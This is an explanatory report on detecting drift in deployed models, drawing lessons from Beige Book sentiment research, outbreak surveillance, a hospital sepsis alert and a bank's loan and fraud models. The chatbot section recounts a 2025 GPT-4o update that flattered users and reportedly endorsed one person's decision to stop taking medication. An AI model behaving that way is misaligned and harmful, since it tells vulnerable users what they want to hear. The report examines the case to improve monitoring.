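Eight times a year, each of the Fed's 12 regional banks asks business owners, community leaders and other contacts how the local economy is doing and writes a report. The Fed publishes the 12 reports and a national summary as the Beige Book, about two weeks before its interest-rate committee meets.

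To compare this text with economic data, researchers use FinBERT, a language model trained on financial writing, to label each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. A common score is

sentiment = (positive − negative) / (positive + negative)

A report with 30 positive and 50 negative sentences scores −0.25.

*Do Anecdotes Matter?* (Du, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board study, relates Beige Book sentiment to US growth in 159 quarters from 1980 to 2019. The table shows how many percentage points higher annualised growth was when sentiment was one point higher, for example 0.5 instead of −0.5.

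| Growth in | Allowing for past growth only | Also allowing for news, interest rates and professional forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The same quarter | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| The next quarter | 2.7 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The Beige Book therefore helps to nowcast growth, and it comes out before the official figure. The last edition in the first quarter of 2025 was published on 5 March, eight weeks before the first estimate of that quarter's GDP. But it adds little to a forecast of the next quarter for anyone who already follows the news and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists. Du and colleagues suggest that journalists and forecasters may already have absorbed what the Beige Book contains. On new data, from 2020 onward, adding sentiment reduced the typical nowcasting error by only 0.6% to 5%, depending on what else the model included, and most of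 these gains could be due to chance.

Sentiment was better at predicting recessions. Even after Du and colleagues controlled for all the other indicators, it helped predict whether the next quarter would fall in a recession. However, the period they studied contains only five recessions.

*The Beige Book's Value for Forecasting Recessions* (Burke and Nelson, 2025), a Boston Fed study, tested whether the Beige Book adds anything to financial indicators such as share prices and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The average sentiment of the district reports helped to predict a recession within three months, but the sentiment of the national summary did not. Burke and Nelson think the summary leaves out too much detail. A one-page digest of staff reports for managers could lose the warning in the same way.

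Burke and Nelson then fitted their models to roughly the first third of the period and tested them on the rest, which included four recessions. At three months, the model with Beige Book sentiment gave fewer false alarms and detected the 1990 recession, which the purely financial model missed. It also detected the 2008 recession sooner, though only after that recession had begun. At twelve months, the gain was unclear, because adding sentiment removed a false alarm in 1995 but made the model late for the 2008 recession, which the financial indicators alone had predicted well in advance. Business contacts seem to be better at describing their current conditions than at predicting conditions a year ahead.

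### When the experts' reports drift

The Cleveland Fed's *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment* simulated a forecaster who had used the district reports since January 1985, refitting the model after each new edition. A simple average of the 12 districts worked better than weights fitted to past data. Its AUROC for detecting a current recession was 0.96, although no forecaster in 1985 could have used a language model like FinBERT to score the text.

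The alarms became unreliable after 2021. The estimated probability of a recession rose well above the 26% alarm threshold in November 2022, in October and November 2023, and in April 2025, but no recession followed. The government's announcement of new tariffs was the obvious trigger for the last alarm, when sentiment fell in all 12 districts. The other two had no such trigger. Before 2021, sentiment rose with GDP growth and fell with inflation. Since then, neither has had a statistically significant effect on sentiment, while its estimated response to interest rates has become five times as large.

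In this report's terms, that is a concept shift in the experts' reports. Business owners still described how they felt, but their gloom no longer meant that output was falling. A bank that relies on its loan officers' impressions would need to check now and then that those impressions still track defaults.

Sentiment alone gave false alarms in 2022 and 2023. This is consistent with Burke and Nelson's finding that financial indicators gave fewer false alarms in those years when combined with sentiment than they did alone. Labour-market detectors also gave a false alarm in that period.

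### Event-based disease surveillance

The Beige Book collects opinions on a fixed schedule. Epidemiologists also need reports of things nobody thought to ask about, such as a cluster of pneumonia with no known cause. *Event-based surveillance* collects such reports from doctors, local news, social media and members of the public, alongside routine counts. It usually has four steps:

1. Staff or software scan the sources for anything that could be an outbreak.
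2. Analysts discard duplicates and irrelevant items, such as an article about a "fever" for a new pop song.
3. They ask a local doctor, laboratory or health authority whether the event is real.
4. If it is, they assess how far it could spread and who should respond.

The third step is often the slowest. Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization (WHO) can ask a government about an unofficial report, and the government should at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours.

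Whether experts noticed the COVID-19 pandemic first depends on whose report we count. On 26 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a doctor in Wuhan, saw an elderly couple with unusual lung scans, and she reported her suspicions the next day. On 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notice leaked online. HealthMap, an automated system in Boston that scans online news, issued an alert late that evening, Boston time, but rated its seriousness at only three out of five. ProMED, an email service run by infectious-disease specialists, followed within the hour with a fuller message that asked readers for information.

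It was already the middle of the next day in Wuhan, and the commission announced 27 cases that afternoon. The two public alerts therefore came at most a few hours before the official announcement, while Zhang's report came four days before it. WHO asked China for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January. Investigators later found patients who had fallen ill in the first half of December, so even Zhang's report came well after the outbreak began.

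*Assessment of Community Event-Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease, Sierra Leone, 2015* (Ratnayake et al., 2016) measured how many reports lead nowhere, which can't be judged from a famous success. Community members reported warning signs such as several deaths in one household. Of 12,126 reports over seven months, 287 (about 2%) met the definition of a suspected case and 16 (about one in 758) proved to be Ebola.

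Those 16 were still 30% of all the Ebola cases found in the study period. In a six-week part of the study, the system also found four of the six patients who had no known link to an earlier case, whom officials could not have found by tracing contacts. By the earlier rule, checking every report was worthwhile if missing a case was more than about 757 times as bad as checking a false lead. That ratio is plausible for Ebola when a check takes one phone call, but it would be absurd for a bank if every check took an analyst a week.

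### Nurses and the sepsis alert

The best-known case of staff noticing a change around a deployed model comes from the University of Michigan's hospital. It used the Epic Sepsis Model, commercial software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, nurses reported that the model was giving too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) attributes the problem to the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed the patient population and made fever weaker evidence of the bacterial infections that the model was meant to catch.

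Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, showed that the nurses were right about the volume of alerts. Three weeks after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day had risen from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts had risen by 43%, even though there were 35% fewer patients.

Wong and colleagues' weekly figures suggest that a simple count of alerts could have revealed the change before Michigan switched the alerts off. Michigan did so between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient entered hospital. In the nine weeks ending with the week of the first case, the share of patients with alerts, pooled across the 24 hospitals, averaged 9.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The share rose to 10.6% the following week, more than three standard deviations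 above the mean, and to 15.2% the week after. A monitor on the pooled figures would have given an alarm at least a week before Michigan acted. But figures from one hospital would have been noisier, and the nurses must have begun to complain some time before the hospital responded, so the alarm may not have come before their complaints.

The hospital could not have learned from a count of alerts whether the extra ones were useful. Nurses had some evidence, because they could see what each alert led to. But nobody has shown that the model became less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed an alert. The hospital still had enough reason to switch the alerts off, because the nurses had shown that they were a burden.

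### Testers and users of chatbots

Two chatbot developers have published accounts of people noticing a fault that the developers' tests missed. In both cases the developer had changed the model or the way it ran, while the world stayed the same, so neither case shows that people detect a change in the world early.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that it endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

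OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released an update that made its model too flattering. The standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it chose to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases on the basis of such impressions, even when the other results look good.

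The testers' warning came at least a few days early, but it was vague. None of them had explicitly flagged flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and it does not say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about the ones that caused no trouble. If testers always feel that something is slightly off, their unease is no evidence against a particular update.

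Later that year, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation from September. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the output, and a third came from the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem, and the company promised more sensitive ones.

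The reports were useful but slow to interpret. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, says the first bug began on 5 August and was fixed on 4 September. In the log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the faults. But each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. For most of August, the first bug also affected only a small percentage of requests, and the complaints looked like normal variation.

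In the spring of 2026, customers again noticed a problem before the experts did. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product that made the results worse. The company began to investigate complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its own employees' use of the product reproduced the problems, partly because two internal experiments hid one of the bugs from staff. Anthropic's engineers knew the system best, but customers were more likely to notice that bug because they used the version that had it. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the public version.

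### Warnings about chatbots and delusions

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial warning that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, the warning began as a "gut feeling" after he tried chatbots himself. Users and their relatives then wrote to him with accounts that seemed to support it. By 2025, newspapers were reporting severe cases, a few of them fatal. Østergaard called for replacing these anecdotes with case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments with volunteers.

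Systematic evidence was slow to follow. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes seven articles on the subject. Six were conceptual, and the other tested how chatbots respond to simulated users.

Østergaard's own group made one of the first measurements by searching the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark, from September 2022 to June 2025, for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health.

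A larger American study appeared in October 2026. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had noticed more patients with delusions about AI, and they searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care since December 2022. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of these patients, or 0.013%. In 64% of these cases the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse, and it rarely seemed to have triggered new ones. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it.

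These figures show that clinicians see such cases, but not how common the cases are. The Danish clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could find only patients whose notes mentioned them. The figures also can't show that chatbots cause psychosis. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. Among 800 million users, that would be 200,000 people a year even if chatbots did no harm, and many of them would probably talk to a chatbot about what they were experiencing. To separate harm from coincidence, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots.

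The timing of the Vanderbilt cases is also ambiguous. Twenty-four of the 28 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with the model's tendency to flatter. But those months make up 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. Growth in users could explain much of the difference, and so could doctors starting to ask about the problem after reading about it.

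Østergaard's warning came more than three years before the Vanderbilt figures. If further research confirms that chatbots worsen delusions, that will have been a very early warning. He calls his opinion on cause and effect "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it.

### Why remembered warnings mislead

Two years after the editorial, Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, called Østergaard's hypothesis "uncomfortably prescient". Journalists rarely write about warnings from 2023 that came to nothing, so anyone who judges experts by their famous warnings is using a sample selected in hindsight.

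Selective memory can make experts seem much more accurate than they are. Suppose experts issue 200 warnings about AI in a year and 10 of them come true. If people later remember eight of the correct warnings but only two of the 190 wrong ones, experts will seem to have been right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

The same selection bias affects nearly all the cases above. We know about the Michigan nurses because the hospital switched off the alerts, and about OpenAI's testers because the release went wrong. The cases also leave out changes that no expert noticed and confident reassurances like Edward Leamer's 2008 paper ruling out a recession. The Beige Book and the Ebola reports are better evidence because researchers could count every report, including those that led nowhere.

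Vague warnings make the problem worse, because almost any later event can seem to confirm them. For example, "Chatbots could be risky for some people" includes no date or number, so it could never be proven wrong.

### Keeping a log

An organisation can avoid these problems by recording every report when it arrives, before anyone knows the outcome. A loan officer's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
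|---|---|
| Date and time | 3 March, 10:40 |
| Reporter | Loan officer, Leeds branch |
| Observation | Four applicants this week had payslips from the same unfamiliar employer |
| Prediction | Over 12% of the branch's March borrowers will miss their second instalment |
| Date to check | 31 May |
| Probability | 30% |
| Had seen the drift monitors? | No |
| Action taken | Staff phoned the employer |

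The prediction turns a feeling into a claim the bank can score. If OpenAI's testers had predicted that the new model would agree with false statements more often than the old one, engineers could have checked in an afternoon. Reporters should still be able to submit an observation without a prediction, since a nurse in a hurry may only have time to write one sentence. Someone else can add a prediction the same day.

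It matters whether a loan officer had seen the drift monitors before reporting a change, because an officer who repeats what is on a dashboard adds no independent evidence. The bank should also ask the same people at regular intervals, as the Fed does, and log their answers even when they are "nothing unusual". Otherwise it can't distinguish a month in which they noticed nothing unusual from one in which they were too busy to write.

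To count misses, the bank needs a separate list of every harmful change it eventually finds, by any means. Suppose it has 50 branches and keeps the log for two years, which gives 1,200 branch-months. Staff give warnings in 60 of them, and the late labels reveal a harmful change in 20. Twelve of the warnings match one of these changes.

- Only 12 of the 60 warnings, or 20%, were right. But a harmful change occurred in just 1.7% of all branch-months, so a warning made one twelve times as likely.
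- Staff noticed 12 of the 20 harmful changes, or 60%, and missed the other eight.
- If seven of the 12 correct warnings came before any automatic alarm, staff were first for seven changes out of 20.

The 20% comes from only 60 warnings, so the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 12% to 32%. The bank will need several years of entries before it can judge individual reporters. Until then, it can pool reporters by role, or check whether about three in ten of the warnings that staff rated at 30% come true.

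The bank should decide in advance what counts as a hit, and the person who scores the predictions shouldn't know who made them. The bank also shouldn't punish staff for false alarms, or they would soon stop reporting anything they weren't sure of, and the log would contain only changes that were already obvious.

A good warning can also look like a false alarm if it prevents the harm it predicts. If phoning the employer exposes a forgery ring and the bank rejects the ring's applications, missed instalments never reach 12%. So the log records the action taken, and the scorer should count the warning as correct if the investigation confirmed the problem. OpenAI could have done the same with its April update by holding it back, testing it for flattery, and crediting the testers if they were right.

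## What can model monitoring take from the other two fields?

Model developers, epidemiologists and central-bank economists all have to act before their true figures arrive. The table compares their positions.

| | Deployed models | Disease surveillance | Central-bank economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Error rate on today's cases | Infections today | Growth this quarter, and whether a recession has begun |
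| Delay of the true figure | Days to years; some labels never arrive | Days to weeks; many infections never enter the count | About a month for GDP; 6.3 months on average for the start of a recession |
| Revisions | Late labels fill in recent months | Late reports fill in recent weeks | Large for GDP, small for unemployment and vacancies |
| Past changes to learn from | Often none in one deployment | New waves most years | 15 US recessions since 1929 |
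| Source of leading indicators | Inputs, upstream records, users, staff | Sewage, web searches, clinics, doctors | Business surveys, job vacancies, share prices |
| Effect of acting on a warning | Can remove the labels that would test it | Can prevent the outbreak it predicted | Can soften the recession and alter the relationships in the data |
| Who bears false alarms | The developer's staff, and users who lose the service | Health workers, and the public if restrictions follow | Households and firms, if interest rates change needlessly |

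Methods that epidemiologists and economists built to handle late and incomplete figures carry over well to model monitoring, which has the same problem. Methods that learn from a long record of outbreaks or recessions mostly don't, because model monitoring has far fewer past changes to learn from.

### Correcting for late labels

Most of the defaults among the bank's newest loans have not happened yet, so dividing defaults so far by loans granted makes these loans look the safest. The bank can correct for this as epidemiologists correct for late case reports, by dividing the defaults so far by the share of defaults that usually occurs by that loan age.

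Suppose the bank grants 3,000 loans a month, and 10% of a year's defaults usually arrive within three months, 40% within six and 75% within nine.

| Age of loans | Defaults so far | Uncorrected rate | Usual share arrived | Estimated final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 150 | 5.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 9 months | 120 | 4.0% | 75% | 5.3% |
| 6 months | 84 | 2.8% | 40% | 7.0% |
| 3 months | 27 | 0.9% | 10% | 9.0% |

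The corrected rates nearly double, although the uncorrected ones make lending appear to be getting safer. The estimate for the newest loans is rough, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Still, if the final rate were 5%, the bank would expect only 15 defaults by month three and would rarely see 27 by chance. The bank therefore has a warning nine months before the labels for those loans are complete.

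The correction fails if borrowers start to default sooner but not more often. The 84 defaults at six months could be 40% of an eventual 210 or 56% of the usual 150. The next three months help distinguish these cases, because the first implies about 74 more defaults and the second about 40. The method also requires that outcomes eventually become known, so it can't be used for rejected applicants or for chatbot harms that nobody reports.

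### Keeping vintages

Archives keep every edition of economic data, so economists can test a recession rule on the figures officials had at the time. A developer can build the same kind of archive by storing each input as the model received it, the output, the model version, and every label with its date of arrival. Staff should add corrections as new entries rather than overwrite old ones. Suppose a loan looks healthy in the bank's June file, but in August staff record a default and date it to May. Testing a June alarm on the August file would use information nobody had in June.

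*Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2026) describes how revisions had, by the end of 2002, turned the unclear GDP figures for 2001 into three consecutive quarterly declines. Even good data are not enough to detect a recession. One model based on interest rates put the probability of a recession at 50% in April 2007 and at 0.1% in August 2008, eight months into the worst recession in decades.

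With vintages, a developer can test rules as Michaillat does, scoring each one only on episodes that came after the data used to choose it. For example, a bank could set its alarm thresholds on the 2024 vintages and score them on the 2025 ones.

Such archives are easy to lose. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lost one hospital group's input and output data because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the extraction came too late. Where privacy rules forbid longer storage, a developer can keep daily summaries, such as the number of applicants in each income band. These are enough to rerun simple monitors, but not to try new ones that need individual records.

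### A sentinel sample of labels

A model's developer can imitate sentinel clinics by having experts label a fixed number of randomly chosen cases each week, using the same rules each time, regardless of what other monitors show. For example, two radiologists might re-read 50 randomly chosen X-rays a week. If they re-read only the images that prompted complaints, the apparent error rate would rise and fall with the number of complaints.

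A sentinel sample of 50 labels a week would detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 15% in under three weeks, according to the CUSUM formula with one false alarm per 1,000 days. A rise from 5% to 8% would take about 22 weeks to detect, so a sample this small protects mainly against large failures.

The sample can also be used to calibrate cheaper indicators, as the volunteers in Rhineland-Palatinate did for sewage. If the model starts to flag more patients, the radiologists' labels show how many of the extra flags are wrong. Loans are harder because no expert can say today who will default next year. Underwriters can give second opinions on a random sample of applications, but they may make the same mistakes as the model.

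### What does not carry over

Economists have only 15 recessions on which to test a detection rule. Even if a rule fixed in advance had caught all 15, its true detection rate could be as low as 82%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a rule that caught three changes out of three, the lower limit is 37%. If a deployment has never gone through a regime change, its record provides evidence about the monitor's false alarms but not about its ability to detect changes. Developers can simulate changes, but this only tests how well the monitor detects the changes they thought of.

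Having few past changes to learn from also makes it risky to choose the detector that would have warned earliest. In Michaillat's tests, the methods that selected rules by how early they first warned did worst on average. With only one or two past changes, a developer could find hundreds of indicators that moved first by chance.

The other fields also have better reasons to expect their indicators to lead. People often shed a virus before they get a test result, so biology and the speed of testing give sewage data a lead over test results. No such sequence guarantees that a model's inputs will drift before its accuracy falls. Developers can look for sequences in their own processes, such as missed instalments before defaults, but they have to find them separately for each application.

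### Does pooling across sites help?

Hospitals often use the same model, so together they see more changes than any one of them does. Suppose each hospital has one local change, such as a new scanner, every four years. A single hospital would need 60 years to see 15 changes, but twenty hospitals together would see that many in three years. Comparing hospitals also helps locate a cause. If only one hospital's flag rate jumps, the cause is probably local, whereas a jump at all twenty in the same week suggests an update from the model's vendor or a shared event such as an epidemic.

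Pooling data from many hospitals helps less than it seems to, because a pandemic that reaches twenty hospitals at once is closer to one event than to twenty. Hospitals also differ, and a rule that works in one place can fail in another, as the Sahm rule did in Japan. It makes more sense for each hospital to keep its own baseline and for all of them to share a record of which alarms turned out to matter.

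Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing patients' images. In *federated* monitoring, each site analyses its own data and sends only summaries to a shared dashboard. *FAMOS*, published in September 2026, tested this at two large NHS trusts, which are groups of public hospitals in the UK. The researchers took 898 existing chest X-rays from the first trust and 564 from the second, and ran them through two commercial AI tools to simulate live use. They monitored three things:

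- **Inputs.** The service flagged 78 of the first trust's 898 images as unusual. Most had a real quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient. But the method sets its threshold just above the 90th percentile of the images it examines, so it would flag nearly a tenth of almost any collection. The 78 flags are therefore not evidence of drift.
- **Outputs.** At the first trust, the charts gave alarms for three findings from one tool and one from the other. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each finding had two charts. Forty stable findings would thus produce about four false alarms by chance.
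- **Agreement.** Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the tools' results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at the first trust. At the second, the fitted rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The readers may have come to rely too much on the tools or may have learned when to trust them, and without true labels the study can't tell which.

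The system worked technically, and results reached the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image arrived. But the second trust's data was lost, so the researchers could not compare inputs or outputs between the two trusts. They also did not measure diagnostic accuracy or try corrective action. The study is good evidence that hospitals can run a shared monitor, but it does not show whether pooling data detects harm sooner.

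### A graded response

A developer can restrict a model for 5% of its cases to see what happens, whereas a central bank can't cut interest rates for 5% of the economy. False alarms therefore do less harm in model monitoring, if someone has decided in advance how to respond. Many organisations have not made that decision. One workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

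Dolin and colleagues propose an order of work for medical models: detect a shift, test whether performance has fallen, find the patients affected, then collect labels for them and recalibrate the model. For an indicator that moves while the usual metrics hold, a practical version has four steps:

1. Check the data for faults and recent upstream changes.
2. Label a targeted sample of the cases behind the alarm.
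3. Narrow the model's use, or add human review for those cases.
4. Retrain the model or withdraw it.

The later steps usually cost more, so by the cost rule for alarm thresholds they need stronger evidence.

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen card payments for fraud, and payments through a new phone wallet jump from 2,000 to 10,000 a day. The measured rate of missed fraud is still 0.2% of payments, but that figure is about 30 days old because customers mostly notice fraud on their monthly statements. Each missed fraud costs £50. A quarter of past alarms of this kind were right.

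An engineer spends a day checking the data, at a cost of £500, and finds no fault. The phone's maker has launched a promotion, so the growth is real.

To label a sample, staff phone 500 randomly chosen wallet customers about payments that the model let through, at £6 a call. At the usual rate they would find one fraud, but they find six, or 1.2%. At that rate, the extra fraud costs £5,000 a day, or £150,000 before it would show up in the usual figures. Because six is a small number, the true cost could be from about £1,200 to £12,000 a day.

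The bank adds review by asking customers to confirm the first wallet payment from any newly added card. This affects 1,500 payments a day and costs £1 each in staff time and abandoned purchases. If it stops 70% of the extra fraud, it saves £3,500 a day at a cost of £1,500. If the extra fraud is at the bottom of the range, the bank makes a net loss of £660 a day, which it can afford while it learns more. Having staff review every wallet payment at £2 each would cost £20,000 a day, more than the fraud even at the top of the range. The evidence therefore justifies narrowing the model's role but not withdrawing it from wallet payments.

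Requiring confirmation also prevents the frauds that would show whether the problem persists. The bank therefore exempts a random 1% of these payments and phones the customers afterwards, at a cost of about £90 a day. If the problem persists, about 20 of the 450 payments exempted each month will be fraudulent, compared with about one if it has stopped.

**Retrain.** Six frauds are too few to train on, but the bank will have more than a thousand when the late labels arrive after a month or two. Retraining costs £60,000. It pays for itself in 20 days if it removes both the remaining £1,500 a day of extra fraud and the need for confirmations. If the fraud came from one gang that has since moved on, the bank can drop the confirmations without retraining and save the £60,000.

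A false alarm that ends after the phone calls costs the bank £3,500. With three false alarms for every real one, the bank spends £10,500 on the false alarms, while confirming the real one saves a net £60,000 over 30 days.

### Legal duties to monitor

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them after release under a written plan. The Act defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from the systems' use to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud, so the requirement would cover the bank's lending model but not its card-screening model.

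The EU postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a voluntary template. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, reports that the standard on quality management had been published and the rest were still in development. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a privacy think tank's analysis from the summer of 2026, reports that the Commission still had to give providers final guidance on reporting serious incidents.

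The start date of the monitoring duty itself is less clear, because the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but not the separate chapter on monitoring. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the amended law generally exempts systems that reach the market before the high-risk requirements apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank's lending model launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt even if its borrowers change completely, because that would not change the model's design.

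Medical AI already falls under older rules. Since May 2021, the EU's medical-device regulation has required manufacturers to monitor their devices after release. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can also order surveillance of particular devices. According to Dolin and colleagues, FDA guidelines also emphasize statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, cited by Rao and colleagues, requires US federal agencies to continuously monitor their own AI.
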